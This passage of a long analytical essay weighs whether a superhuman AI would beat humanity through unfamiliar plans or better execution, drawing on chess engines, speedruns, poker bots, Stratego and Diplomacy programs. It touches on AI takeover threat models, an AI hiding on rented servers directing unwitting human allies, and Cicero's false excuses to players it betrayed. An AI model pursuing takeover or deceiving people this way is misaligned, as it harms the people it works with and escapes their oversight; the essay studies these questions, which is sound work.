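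The trade-off has a mathematical form. An agent with unlimited computation picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility. A limited agent also has to choose how to think, so it looks for the computation *c* that maximizes

max over a of E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

Here u(x) is the value of an outcome x, and E_c is the agent's estimate of the expected value after doing that computation. Subgoals are worthwhile when the computation they save outweighs the loss in decision quality. As computation becomes easier to get, the agent has less reason to use subgoals.

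An AI would need enormous computing power to plan without subgoals, though. With ten options at each step, a 50-step plan has 10^50 possible versions. Dividing the plan into five stages of ten steps leaves only 5 × 10^10 sequences to examine. A machine a trillion times faster than a person could search every option only 12 steps further ahead. So an AI making a long plan with many options at each step would almost certainly need subgoals too, or some other shortcut. Griffiths's argument still implies that they need not be human subgoals. The AI's stages could be much longer than a person could keep in mind, or lead to intermediate results that people have no name for.

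Griffiths also expects machines to develop humanlike habits when they face humanlike limits. His example is a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. An AI hiding on a few rented servers, with copies that could rarely message each other, might face similar limits. If it depended on human allies, it would also have to give them instructions they could follow, though they might not know what the instructions were for.

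### Chess endings that nobody can follow

Some chess endings can be played with hardly any subgoals. For positions with only a few pieces left, programmers can build a complete table by working backward. They list every checkmate, then every position from which White can give checkmate on the next move, then every position in which Black cannot avoid reaching one of those, and so on. The finished table gives a best move for every position, so choosing a move requires no judgment.

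In 1991 Lewis Stiller used this method on endings with six pieces, including the kings. He found that a rook and knight beat two knights in 78% of positions, although the longest win took 243 moves to reach a simpler ending. In 2000 Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer calculated the same ending through to checkmate and found that the longest win takes 262 moves. A grandmaster who plays through it understands little more than a beginner about why each move is best. A later table with seven pieces contains a forced win of 549 moves, in which White's king moves over nearly the whole board and positions a hundred moves apart look equally far from a win.

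These wins remain hard to understand even after they succeed. Endgame tables have also shown that some plans experts had considered and rejected do work. In 1851 the analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz concluded that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by forming a fortress, a defensive position that the attacker cannot break. The tables showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves.

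This only partly supports Yudkowsky, because the table's execution is also flawless and p.b. could claim it too. It does show that perfect play can look meaningless to a strong human. But the 262-move win is the longest of its kind, and people can learn some of the others. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, said as a boy that he could win a certain ending and then failed against a computer that was using a table. The next morning he announced that he had worked out the strategy in bed, and he beat the computer with flawless play. A table of the fastest wins also isn't designed to find the clearest ones, and a slower win may be much easier to explain.

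The method also cannot grow much further. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. A compressed table for seven pieces takes up 18.4 terabytes, one for eight would need roughly 100 times as much, and a full game starts with 32 pieces. No AI could make such a table for the real world, so an AI would have to rely on patterns, as human players do.

### Speedruns

In the LessWrong exchange between King and p.b., another commenter suggested that speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible, were a better analogy than chess. The best speedruns often look insane to casual players. In 2012 a player called Zfg used a glitch in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* to jump from the first dungeon to the last, which cut the record by almost 12 minutes, to just under 35 minutes. An AI might likewise act in the world without regard for how anyone meant it to work.

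People make tool-assisted speedruns by running a game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, and choosing the input for every frame of video. They can save the game, rewind it and inspect its memory as often as they like. The finished run may require inputs that no human could produce.

Such plans depend on conditions that an AI in a conflict would mostly lack. Nobody has an exact emulator of a society, and an AI that tried to take over might get only one attempt. Small errors also grow quickly in many physical systems. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's location grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. Even a thousandfold improvement in measurement would add only about four predictable bounces. An AI could correct errors as they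 arose, but then it would be adapting instead of following a script, which favors plans that can tolerate surprises.

Software is an exception because an attacker who has a copy of a program can test that exact program as many times as necessary, looking for the equivalent of Zfg's glitch. If an AI used speedrun-like tricks, it would be more likely to use them on computer systems than on crowds or governments.

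Speedruns also show that people can copy a plan that looks insane. On October 31, 2026, the player Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes and 54.299 seconds. The best tool-assisted run under the same rules, from 2019, is only 0.034 seconds faster. So an unusual plan may not give a lasting advantage once opponents have seen it. But Niftski's run came seven years after the tool-assisted one, and a conflict with an AI could be over much sooner.

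Another commenter in the exchange pointed out that early speedruns usually look like exceptionally good ordinary play with a few insane moves. That may be a better model for the first AI able to defeat humanity, because it would have had little time to refine its methods.

### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they believe it is easy to predict that humanity would, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. In the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* updates the chess example by replacing Deep Blue with Stockfish 17 and extends the argument to AIs that steer the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as such AIs get smarter, it becomes harder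 to predict their actions but easier to predict that they will reach their goals.

Another part of the supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, rejects a version of the case for unusual strategies popular in films, where a ten-year-old might beat the former world champion Magnus Carlsen by "making illogical moves" that no professional would consider. Yudkowsky and Soares think real intelligence works the other way around. If Carlsen plays a move that looks bad to you, you check the board to see what you missed.

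A player like Carlsen can be called *efficient relative to you*, meaning that he may make mistakes, but you can't predict any of them. Stock prices are similar. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because they like Super Mario is buying from people who also know about Super Mario. The price may turn out to be too high or too low, but most people can't tell which in advance.

In this version, the AI's plan should work at least as well as the best one you can think of for it, but it need not be strange. If the best plan is a familiar one, the AI will use it. King expected a plan that looks dumb because so many plans do, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would expect one only where it worked better than the sensible alternatives.

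Even this minimum doesn't always hold for superhuman programs. People learned to provoke KataGo into blunders that any good player can see. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that humans still understand some positions better than Stockfish does, even though it beats them. After AlphaGo lost a game, Yudkowsky wrote that the range in which a program is partly superhuman but still has flaws people can exploit may be wider than he had thought. An odd move by a superhuman program is therefore usually worth studying, but it is sometimes a mistake.

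### Would the best plans look elegant?

p.b. thinks that the better play gets, the more beautiful and elegant it tends to be, and offers AlphaZero as the example. A commenter used Griffiths's argument to disagree. Plans by an AI with far more time and computation than people have would not necessarily look dumb, but they might not break down into parts small enough for human working memory. For this commenter, the endgame tables are a better guide than AlphaZero.

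A table has a separate entry for every position, so it needs no general rules. AlphaZero, by contrast, has to fit everything it learned into a network of limited size, so it must rely on patterns, which people can often learn to see. A real-world AI would be much more like AlphaZero in this respect, which is a point in p.b.'s favor.

But people can only appreciate a pattern if they know the facts behind it. An air conditioner compresses a gas, lets it give off heat outdoors, and then expands it to absorb heat indoors. An engineer would find this fairly elegant, but Yudkowsky's 11th-century reader would have thrown the diagram away. An AI's winning plan could be as elegant as p.b. expects, and the people it was meant to defeat might still not recognize it.

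## The case that each depends on the other, with poker and Diplomacy

A third view is that planning and execution depend on each other, rather than being separate advantages as in the arguments so far. On this view, some plans are good only for a player precise enough to carry them out, so a player who becomes more precise should also choose different plans. In the darts example, a steady player aims at the treble 20, while a wild thrower aims somewhere safer.

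Long plans give another example. Suppose that if every step succeeds, a 10-step plan works half the time and a 1,000-step plan always works. People who get 99% of steps right have a 45% chance of winning with the short plan and a 0.004% chance with the long one. An AI that gets 99.99% right has a 50% chance with the short plan and a 90% chance with the long one. The AI is therefore right to choose a plan that people are right to dismiss.

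If conflicts work like this, King and p.b. could both be right. The AI's plan would look bad to experts because it would work badly if they tried it, and it would win because of the AI's execution. This also gives King a better argument than pointing to how many plans look dumb. Experts usually judge a plan by what would happen if people tried it, so they may wrongly dismiss plans that would work only for a more precise player.

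### Four combinations of plan and execution

A two-by-two comparison can test this view. A human and an AI each carry out two plans, one made by a human and one by an AI, always against the same human opponent. The win rates in this example are invented.

| | Human execution | AI execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human plan | 50% | 85% |
| AI plan | 55% | 95% |

Win rates are awkward to add up because they cannot exceed 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem by converting a win rate w to ln(w / (1 − w)), which is 0 for an even match. Elo ratings use the same scale in different units, and 1.0 in log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

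In log-odds of winning, AI execution alone adds 1.73 and the AI plan alone adds 0.20. If the two advantages were independent, a player with both would win about 87% of games. The AI in the table wins 95%, or 2.94 in log-odds, so about 1.0 comes from combining the two. The AI plan adds 1.21 when the AI executes it, compared with 0.20 when the human does.

The size of this joint part depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, it is only 5 of the 45 that the AI gains. The evidence that the two advantages depend on each other would be more convincing if the AI's plan helped the AI but made the human do worse. If the human had won only 45% of games with the AI's plan, for example, the two advantages would not be independent on any scale.

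### What the usual tests can miss

Researchers rarely have all four numbers. In the invented example, a handicap test, which holds the AI to human speed or accuracy, would cut its win rate from 95% to 55%. Part of that loss would come from a plan that the AI could no longer carry out properly, so it would be a mistake to credit execution alone with nearly all of the AI's advantage.

A copying test measures how much of the gap between humans and the AI closes when humans learn the AI's plans. Here the humans' win rate would rise only from 50% to 55%, so the test would suggest that the AI's plans hardly matter, even though the AI's win rate would drop from 95% to 85% if it had to use human plans.

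Running both tests doesn't solve the problem, because both measure how well the AI's plan works with human execution, not how well an AI would do with a human plan. Without measuring the latter, nobody can tell how much of the AI's advantage comes from combining its plan with its execution and how much is its ordinary advantage in execution.

The tests can go wrong in other ways. If a handicapped AI is free to retrain, it may switch to a plan that suits a slower player. The handicap may also leave some superhuman ability untouched. This is a particular concern in real-time games, where programs such as DeepMind's AlphaStar can control their units very precisely. People in a copying test may imitate an AI's moves without knowing when to make them. They may also become more precise as they practice, which would make better execution look like a benefit of the plan.

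*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) came close to the two-by-two comparison, with chess programs in place of people. Each team had a strong program and a copy of Maia, a program that imitates weak human players, and a coin flip before each move decided which of the two made it. One team's strong program was a small version of Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. The other team's strong program considered who might make the next two moves. It scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but when both had weak partners, its team scored 66.5%.

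Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances compared with 1.16. But its partner's moves lost 3.37 points, while those of Leela's partner lost 4.21. The program left its partner in positions that were easier to play, and it set traps for the other team's Maia. So the best move for a strong player was often the wrong one when a weak player might have to follow it up. Hamade and colleagues note that people who take an engine's advice in their own games have the same problem.

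### Bets that experts had dismissed

Poker offers the best real case for the third view. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share five public ones. In each of up to four rounds, they can bet any amount up to all their chips. A player who won't match a bet gives up the pot, so a large enough bet can win with a worthless hand.

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against four top specialists. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Libratus's developers, Brown and Sandholm, reports a margin of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets) and a probability of 0.0002 that luck would produce such a result.

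Libratus often made overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Noam Brown said people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, and perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An expert with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes wondering whether Libratus was bluffing. Brown said many top players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players who go all in for no reason.

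So experts had seen this plan and rejected it as bad. The bet sizes Libratus considered show how far it departed from normal play. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) lists its options when betting first in the final round: a quarter, a half, one, two, four or eight times the pot, or all its chips. The same model included no opponent bets between the size of the pot and all in.

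### Why a large bluff needs more precision

A simplified final round shows what makes overbets difficult. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. The pot is P, the bet is b, and a share x of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls (matches the bet) wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against a strong hand, so a call earns on average

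x(P + b) − (1 − x)b = x(P + 2b) − b

The opponent gains nothing by calling or folding if this is zero, which happens when

x = b / (P + 2b)

A balanced bettor is therefore bluffing on one third of pot-sized bets (b = P) and about 48% of bets of ten times the pot (b = 10P).

If the bettor bluffs 5 percentage points too often, each call earns the opponent an average of 0.05(P + 2b), which is 0.15P against a pot-sized bet and 1.05P against the overbet. A balanced bet wins P on average, so the error costs the bettor 15% of the value of a pot-sized bet and more than the whole value of the overbet.

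The larger bet is attractive because it supports more bluffs. For every strong hand, a balanced player can bluff with an average of 0.5 weak hands when betting the size of the pot, and 0.91 when betting ten times the pot. Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen solved a game of this kind and found that the bettor should always bet everything. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, points out that this holds even when it means betting a million chips into a pot of one.

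The bettor's average winnings per strong hand show how precision changes the choice of bet. The figures assume that weak hands are plentiful and that the opponent knows the share of bluffs and responds optimally.

| Share of bluffs | Bet equal to the pot | Bet of ten times the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.50P | 1.91P |
| 5 points too high | 1.38P | −0.11P |
| 5 points too low | 1.40P | 1.74P |

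A balanced player should make the larger bet, but one who bluffs 5 percentage points too often should make the smaller one. This reversal would support the third view on any scale.

But the last row shows that imprecise players can deliberately bluff too rarely and still earn more from overbets than from perfectly balanced pot-sized bets. An opponent would also need to see the cards behind about 400 such bets to be reasonably sure of a 5-point excess. In this simplified game, then, imprecision isn't a good enough reason for people to avoid overbets altogether. In real poker, they also have to choose the right moments and hands for overbets, which is where an earlier program went wrong.

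### The program that lost with the same idea

Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, also made enormous bets. Jason Les, one of four professionals who played it in spring 2015, described it going all in for $19,750 with only $500 in the pot. Claudico lost the 80,000-hand match by 732,713 chips, or 0.0916 big blinds per hand.

Claudico chose poor hands for some of its bluffs. A player holding the ace of spades, for example, knows that nobody else can have a spade flush (five cards of one suit) with that ace. In Card Player's *Capture The Flag*, Les explained that Claudico sometimes bet as if it had the best possible flush when he held a card that ruled this out, so he knew it was bluffing. The program grouped equally weak hands together, even when one was much better for bluffing because it contained a card that made a strong opposing hand less likely.

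Les also said people rarely make such bets because "it is so difficult to balance appropriately." He thought people would lean toward bluffing or toward betting only their good hands, while Claudico could keep the proportions right. Les had just beaten Claudico, and his explanation is almost exactly the third view. Another reason he gave was that the players started each hand with twice as many chips as is usual online, which left more room for huge bets than in his normal games.

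Claudico's developers removed the largest bets partway through the match because of the badly chosen bluffs. But the professional Dong Kim later told Ganzfried, one of the developers, that the players' own analysis showed Claudico had been making money with those bets. So the large bets seem to have worked even with flawed execution, and Claudico seems to have lost the match for other reasons. One known weakness was that it rounded its opponents' bets to sizes it had already studied. In one hand, this made it misjudge the pot so badly that it wrongly folded after putting in more than half its chips.

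Libratus corrected both faults. It first worked out an approximate strategy for a simplified version of the game by playing against itself, gradually shifting toward actions that would have done better. From the third betting round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy during play, treating every hand separately and responding to the exact size of each bet. In a small version of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that responding to exact bet sizes this way reduced what a perfect opponent could win from 1.465 big blinds per hand to 0.119. Each night, Libratus also worked out better replies to some of the opening-round bet sizes its opponents had used most.

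Les and Kim played in both matches (CNN, 2017), and the human team went from a clear win to a much larger loss. Both programs used overbets, so overbetting alone cannot explain the change. Better execution probably explains much of it, although the other two professionals were different and Libratus improved in many ways at once.

Neither match shows how Libratus would have done with only human bet sizes. The closest evidence is an experiment against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. Libratus won by 0.059 big blinds per hand when limited to the bet sizes in that program's simplified game, and the full version used in the competition won by 0.063, each with a margin of error of 0.028. The extra options therefore made little measurable difference against this opponent. But Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes were not human ones, and the experiment could not measure how huge bets affect human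 players, who may get flustered or spend five minutes worrying about them.

### What the professionals copied

Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, named two advantages that Libratus had over people. It could balance about ten bet sizes, keeping the right mix of strong hands and bluffs at each one, while people manage one or two. It was also better at choosing a size, from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. The first advantage is mainly execution and the second is strategy, but they are hard to separate, because using ten sizes is dangerous for a player who cannot balance them.

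In poker, a strategy also includes how often to take each action. Brown and Sandholm write that the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it. A chess player can copy a good move exactly, but someone who copies one of Libratus's overbets has copied only one random outcome of its strategy. To copy the strategy itself, they would have to know what Libratus would have done with every other hand it might have held.

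According to Brown, overbets were one of the main things the experts planned to do more after the match, and they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. He also said that all professionals now train with programs. The spread of overbets suggests that human players had been missing an idea as well as the precision to use it. But Brown was judging the influence of his own program, and he did not say how much of the gap the professionals closed. Their results also would not show whether strategy or execution mattered more, because training with programs improves both.

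*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) reports that, despite the programs' victories, poker research had produced relatively few lessons that aspiring players could easily apply. Players can easily pick up the idea of overbetting, but not a full set of probabilities for every hand.

The professionals lost to Libratus even though they received, at the end of each day, a record of every hand it had held, including those it would normally have kept hidden. Brown told Imbue, an AI research company, that the aim in poker had been a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. In a two-player game like this one, an exactly balanced strategy has that property, and an opponent who copied it perfectly could expect only to break even.

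### More players and more hidden pieces

Overbets also work with more than two players. Dharna and colleagues describe how Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program, used them in six-player poker and beat professionals too.

The board game Stratego has far more hidden information than Texas hold'em. Each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in hold'em. In 2022 the program DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on an online platform, according to DeepMind (2022), but the best humans remained stronger.

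*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Top human players usually beat one another by very small margins. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won matches against three leading players of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side that rewards bluffing and risk even more.

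Sokota and colleagues explain that people find the right frequencies hard to judge because making one choice more often changes the value of the others, including choices the player would have made with different hidden pieces. A program can adjust all these frequencies together over millions of practice games, whereas a person has to rely on intuition. This supports the idea that precise randomization makes possible plans that people cannot use well. But we can't tell from the score against Niemeijer how much came from better frequencies and how much from better ideas about where to put the pieces or when to attack.

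### Plans that a Diplomacy expert could copy

In Diplomacy, by contrast, the surprising plans needed much less precision. Seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers, which support armies and fleets. A player needs 18 to win. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and success usually depends on alliances. Players can build new units only in the home centers they started with. In Gunboat, or no-press, Diplomacy, they cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

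Meta's program Diplodocus learned this version partly from human games and partly from self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a method that makes each player's policy π maximize

expected score − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where τ is a policy that imitates humans and D measures how far π departs from it. A large λ keeps the player close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue the score more freely. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of values for λ, but after the first turn it used a very small one itself. It could therefore choose unusual plans while expecting fairly human replies.

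Each game in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament had one program playing with six anonymous humans. Two versions of the program Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be about 14%, and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. The margins of error were too large to show that they were better than the best humans. DORA, a program that learned without any human games, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. It did well with copies of itself, but people did not cooperate the way those copies did. Unusual plans had little value here if they depended on partners who didn't understand them.

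Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop another Meta program, told Dharna and colleagues about several of Diplodocus's surprising plans. Germany is traditionally an army power, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, but most French players didn't take advantage because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

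An expert can decide to build fleets or leave a home center undefended without making thousands of exact choices. Zijlstra copied part of the approach. When under attack, he now pushes for areas that are easier to defend, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of prioritizing his home centers. He said this helped him match the program's performance for a long time in one tournament. In the two-by-two comparison, the AI's plan seems to have helped a good deal even with human execution.

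He still refuses to play the full German opening because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in, though he suspects it could raise the average results of experienced players, himself included. Experienced players learn to wait, see who is friendly and aim for consistent results, whereas Diplodocus accepted risk to maximize its expected score. A copying test that counted only what people were willing to play would therefore underestimate the plan.

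Zijlstra's account is one person's recollection, and experts disagreed about how well Diplodocus played. Bakhtin and colleagues gave three experts anonymous games to assess, a different set for each. Two thought the version that strayed further from human play during training was exceptional or very strong. The third called it very weak and complained that it abandoned its own position for adventures that mostly failed. Since that version averaged 26% in the tournament, its risks clearly succeeded overall, but the third expert may have been right about the games in that set.

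Diplodocus's plans may also be easier to counter than Libratus's. The naval opening worked because French players misread it. Since it is easy to copy, it could soon become common, and French players would then presumably learn to attack Germany's weak border. Libratus's balanced overbets, by contrast, remain good even when the opponent understands them perfectly.

Cicero, the program Zijlstra helped develop, plays the full game, including negotiation in ordinary language. Its developers designed it to send only messages that matched its plans, so when it intended to betray someone, it usually sent them nothing. On the next turn it often apologized for not seeing the player's message in time. Many players believed this and kept working with it. Cicero had presumably picked up this very human excuse from the human games it learned from. Like a bluff in poker, the excuse worked only if Cicero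 didn't use it too often on the same person.

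## Chess: fewer mistakes or better ideas

King and p.b. drew opposite conclusions from chess, and there is evidence for both because chess programs have changed so much. Deep Blue calculated using ideas that people had given it. AlphaZero learned without human games, and some recent programs have beaten grandmasters after starting without a rook.

### Human ideas, deeper calculation

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 but won the rematch in 1997, the first time a program had beaten a top player in a match at classical speed, which gives each side hours per game. Deep Blue's ideas were largely human. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin was IBM's official consultant for the rematch, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) attributes the early engines' superhuman strength to computing capacity,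 which let them consider orders of magnitude more variations than a person can.

p.b.'s description fits Deep Blue well, then. But deep calculation can also produce moves that break the principles it started from. An engine that values a queen at nine pawns will still give up its queen if it calculates that it will win back more a few moves later. Someone who had dismissed the sacrifice on principle would be surprised, even though the engine knows no principle that they don't.

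### What counting mistakes can show

If engines win through execution, we should be able to measure playing strength by counting mistakes. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master (the title below grandmaster), began doing this after the 2006 world championship match, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of using a computer. Regan (2026) recalls in *Chess Research and Public Interests* that he tried to reproduce the accusation by counting how often a player's moves matched an engine's first choice and how much value the other moves lost. He also adopted the principle that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when it is further ahead of the alternatives. A player can therefore match an engine often just by reaching positions where the right move is obvious.

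An engine's scores are also an imperfect standard, because the engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) avoided this problem by using endgame tables, which give the result of perfect play for positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened that result. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions from amateur games and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. Among the amateur games, they concentrated on those with three minutes per player.

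Anderson and colleagues tried to predict blunders from the player's rating, the time available and the difficulty of the position. Their simplest measure of difficulty was the number of legal moves and how many of them were blunders. Difficulty predicted blunders much better than either rating or time did.

In one sense, accuracy explains all of playing strength, because mistakes decide chess games. But neither a count of blunders nor an average loss per move shows what caused the mistakes. For example, a player who believed Kling and Horwitz's old analysis might stop trying to win with two bishops against a knight. By the standard of the endgame tables, that would be a blunder, but it would come from a wrong idea rather than a miscalculation.

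The finding about difficulty also suggests a way to win that neither measure captures. Anderson and colleagues mention *speculative play*, which means choosing, among moves that lead to the same result, the one most likely to make the opponent err. If the position predicts errors better than the player's rating does, giving an opponent hard positions could help more than avoiding small errors of one's own. A measure of average loss would treat this skill as a weakness whenever the move that set the harder problem had a slightly lower value.

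### What AlphaZero found

AlphaZero offers the best evidence for new ideas in chess. In a 1,000-game match, it beat a version of Stockfish that still used a handwritten formula to score positions, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. AlphaZero examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second, so it must have judged positions better, or at least chosen better which ones to examine. We can infer less from the match about its advantage over people, because AlphaZero still examined tens of thousands of positions per second, far more than a person can.

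AlphaZero often gave up pieces for advantages that took many moves to appear. It also often pushed its rook pawns, the ones at the edges of the board, which human players had often left on their starting squares. Schut and colleagues worried that people who study its games will notice mainly what they already have words for, so in a 2025 study in the journal PNAS they looked for ideas inside the program instead.

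The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the neural network's internal activity and searched for the simplest directions that matched the plans AlphaZero chose. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and another program could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that clearly showed each remaining concept.

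Four grandmasters, three rated 2700–2800 and one rated 2600–2700, tried to solve a set of puzzles without help, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
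| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large gain for players who had little left to learn from ordinary training, but the sample is small, and the first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra answers. There was also no comparison group that studied other puzzles. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might just have become better at guessing what kind of move it plays.

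The puzzles show what the new ideas were like. In one, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The extra step drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice a queen a few moves later. In another, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural" even while working out why it was strong.

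Players already knew every idea in these plans. Schut and colleagues point out that luring a pawn forward is standard, and suggest that AlphaZero differs mainly in when it considers an idea relevant. People learn rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, that narrow what they consider. These plans therefore mostly belong with those that look bad to experts, but the grandmasters called them clever as soon as they saw the calculations. That reaction fits poorly with King's prediction of dumb-looking plans and with p.b.'s expectation that an AI would win with less than brilliant ones.

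The grandmasters did not always use the ideas they had learned. In their notes on the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. One concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying this concept but missed a similar move afterwards.

### How much did human chess change?

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people who copied AlphaZero's ideas didn't improve noticeably, which may mean that those ideas were not a large part of its strength. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years and revealed no shortcut to winning. Its main lessons were to push the pawn on the h-file a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. In world championship games, the average loss per move did not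 drop suddenly in the 2000s or 2010s. The essay concludes that engines do what people do, such as controlling the center and protecting the king, but more effectively and consistently.

This is good evidence that AlphaZero found no trick that anyone could copy, but weaker evidence about its ideas in general. People have studied openings more than any other part of the game, so a program was least likely to find something new there. Average loss also depends on how difficult the positions are, and two champions who have both prepared with engines may give each other harder problems than their predecessors did. As with any copying test, people may also gain little from plans that need a machine's precision.

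Chess comes close to providing the combination that was missing in poker, a human plan with machine execution. Deep Blue and, until 2020, Stockfish roughly fit that description. Both could beat the best humans, so a program didn't need new ideas to win. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish shows that better judgment still added a lot against another engine. We can't determine from that result how much of a modern engine's advantage over people comes from judgment and how much from calculation, because the engine uses both to choose each move.

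### Starting without a piece

At equal material, engines beat people so easily that the result reveals little about how they do it. Chess players have long made uneven games interesting by having the stronger player give *odds*, which means starting without one or more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal used odds to ask how large an advantage in resources can make up for lower intelligence.

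The experiment tested whether titotal, an amateur, could beat Stockfish 14 when the engine started without a rook, two bishops or a queen. titotal estimated the chance of winning with equal material at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 Elo points, and thought even this was probably too generous.

Readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It wasn't designed to play from positions like these, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. One reader, rated around 2100 on the chess site Lichess, beat the newer Stockfish 16 on the first attempt when the engine started without a rook. The same reader lost badly to a version of Leela, AlphaZero's open-source relative, that started without its queen, even though Leela is weaker than Stockfish in ordinary chess and had the larger handicap.

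Leela became good at odds chess in less than two years. Before that, Komodo Dragon had the best results against grandmasters at knight odds (starting without a knight), with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses at 15 minutes per player, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). The grandmaster David Navara convincingly beat the first odds version of Leela in March 2024. Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games, and Leela began to win matches. The table gives scores in points and leaves out the few seconds players gain with each move.

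| Date | Opponent | Leela started without | Minutes per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | 3 to 5 | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | a knight | 15 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | mostly 3 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60 | lost the match |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | 3 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 | 9.5–4.5 |
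| February to December 2025 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | a rook | mostly 3 | 44.5–14.5 |
| November 2025 | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | a rook | 90 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | a queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3 | 14–20 |

*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess, had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, later offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of blitz games (a few minutes per player) in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes more than 400 games by titled players, with three minutes per player and one extra second per move. Only Xiong finished with a winning record, after losing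 more games than he won on his first day.

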